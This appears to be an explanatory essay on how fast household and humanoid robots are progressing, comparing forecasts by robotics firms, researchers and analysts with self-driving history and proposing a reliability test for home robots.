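Holson had thought the hardest of his first fifteen chores might take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence alone demonstrated ten of the fifteen within three and a half months, according to Understanding AI. He explains in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* that he had also expected the key and sock chores to require hands with many fingers, and washing the gripper to require a robot that could safely get wet, but Physical Intelligence did all three with simple pincers.

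His second list has held up better. More than seven months after he published it, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the fifteen new tasks. This is some evidence that he chose harder tasks the second time, but it may also mean that fewer companies tried, since those that had already won publicity from the first list had less to gain from the second.

Most forecasts about AI in general have underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

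Company leaders did much worse on self-driving cars. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In 2016, Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. A decade later, driverless taxis still run in only a limited number of cities, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

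AI researchers were also too hopeful about driving, judging by their own later forecasts. Respondents to the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at retail work by 2031. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for both.

Forecasts about delivery companies also look too high, including Coco's prediction of 10,000 robots in 2026 and the analysts' revenue forecast for Serve. Serve's shortfall came mainly from a lack of orders, so a company can miss its targets even if its robots work as well as it hoped.

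Much of the disagreement about robots is about whether they will improve like language models or like self-driving cars. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think that robots' learning to handle objects now feels like self-driving did in 2015, although they also call the recent progress a real breakthrough. The comparison with cars seems better for deployment, because a robot company has to build and repair machines, each of which can break something, whereas a software company can give a new model to millions of users overnight. But household robots' mistakes are less likely to kill anyone than a car's, so companies may be able to release them at a lower level of reliability.

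### Who expects home robots soon

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, is among the most optimistic. He told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself. He reasons that AI models can already plan complicated jobs, so once a robot can reliably perform individual dexterous actions, software can combine them.

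Théophile Gervet, the president of the start-up Genesis AI, similarly thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks that take five to ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. The RoboDojo results give this view some support, because an AI model that wrote its own control programs completed 44 per cent of the long sequences.

Understanding AI objects that planning and doing are hard to separate. Someone assembling a wardrobe may discover halfway through that a panel is warped, and change the plan. If one model plans and another controls the arms, new information like this may not reach the planning model. Memory is also a limit. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can retain up to 15 minutes of its own actions, but assembling a wardrobe may take hours.

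Gajewski's argument also depends on how reliably the robot performs each act. Suppose assembling a robot takes 500 acts. If the robot gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish about 61 per cent of its attempts. If it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it will finish fewer than 1 in 100.

Hindustan Times expects robots to start with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. Its main reason is wear, since doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every three seconds would reach that number in just under three years if the robot worked 16 hours a day, or in about 23 years if it worked two hours a day in a home.

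Overheating has a similar effect. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now work for five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Those breaks might be acceptable in a household but not on a moving production line.

In early 2026 Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said the company's humanoid would start by sorting parts in factories, move on to assembly, and enter homes perhaps five to ten years later. Factory work wears robots out faster, but factories are more predictable and people can be kept away from the robots. Agility still keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers. 1X plans to put humanoids into homes by the end of 2026, but has excluded families with young children from its testing programme. The evidence so far favours Playter's order, because the best record of reliable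 folding comes from Dyna's robots in a commercial laundry rather than a home.

In an April 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), Physical Intelligence's founders said a 15-year path for home robots, similar to that of self-driving cars, was realistic. Their robots were 50 to 80 per cent reliable in unfamiliar homes at the time, and they wanted 98 to 99 per cent before selling them to households. Reaching that would mean cutting failures to between a tenth and a fiftieth of the 2025 rate. Even then, they expected to need human backup, with a remote operator finishing the chores that went wrong.

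### What the builders say

At the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, several people who build robots or their parts doubted that robots were ready to work on their own. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told TechCentral.ie that most humanoids on show are either controlled remotely by a person or do very specific chores. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot, a large Chinese manufacturer, said there was not enough data for robots to run fully on their own at scale. John Black of Brain Corp thought vision-language-action models were "nowhere close" to the necessary safety levels, because they don't always behave the same way twice and their makers can't fully see why.

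These people also have commercial interests. Brain Corp's robots do single jobs, such as cleaning floors, so Black benefits if customers distrust general-purpose machines. Bi's doubts are more persuasive, because AgiBot sells humanoids and would gain by claiming they were ready. Gajewski has an incentive to predict rapid progress, because his laboratory benefits if investors expect it.

Brooks, who had also doubted that current training methods would produce dexterous hands, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from a laboratory demonstration to a deployed robot in less than ten years. He was describing robots that work by themselves. Dyna's towel-folding robots would be an exception if they do too, since robot foundation models are only a few years old, but Dyna has not published how often staff help them.

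| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Gajewski: a robot that can assemble copies of itself by about the end of 2028 | No robot has done it by then without a person finishing the work |
| Hindustan Times: low-intensity work first, perhaps at home | Robots work full shifts in factories and restaurant kitchens while home robots still need remote drivers |
| Playter: homes from about 2031 to 2036 | Ordinary households use them widely before 2031, or only in trials after 2036 |
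| Builders at the summit: many jobs on command are still far off | By 2028, robots do dozens of different chores in unfamiliar homes without remote drivers |

Most of these forecasts do not specify an acceptable failure rate, so optimists and sceptics could both claim to be right about the same machine. For example, a robot that successfully cleaned a kitchen on 80 per cent of evenings would be a remarkable invention, but its owner would still have to check the kitchen every morning.

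A company that thinks its home robot is ready could settle much of this with a short, cheap test. If the robot did 300 chores in a row without a failure, we could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that it fails less than about once in 100 chores. Ten robots in ten unfamiliar homes, each doing three chores a day, would finish the test in ten days. Someone outside the company would have to choose the homes and chores, and count every time a person helped.
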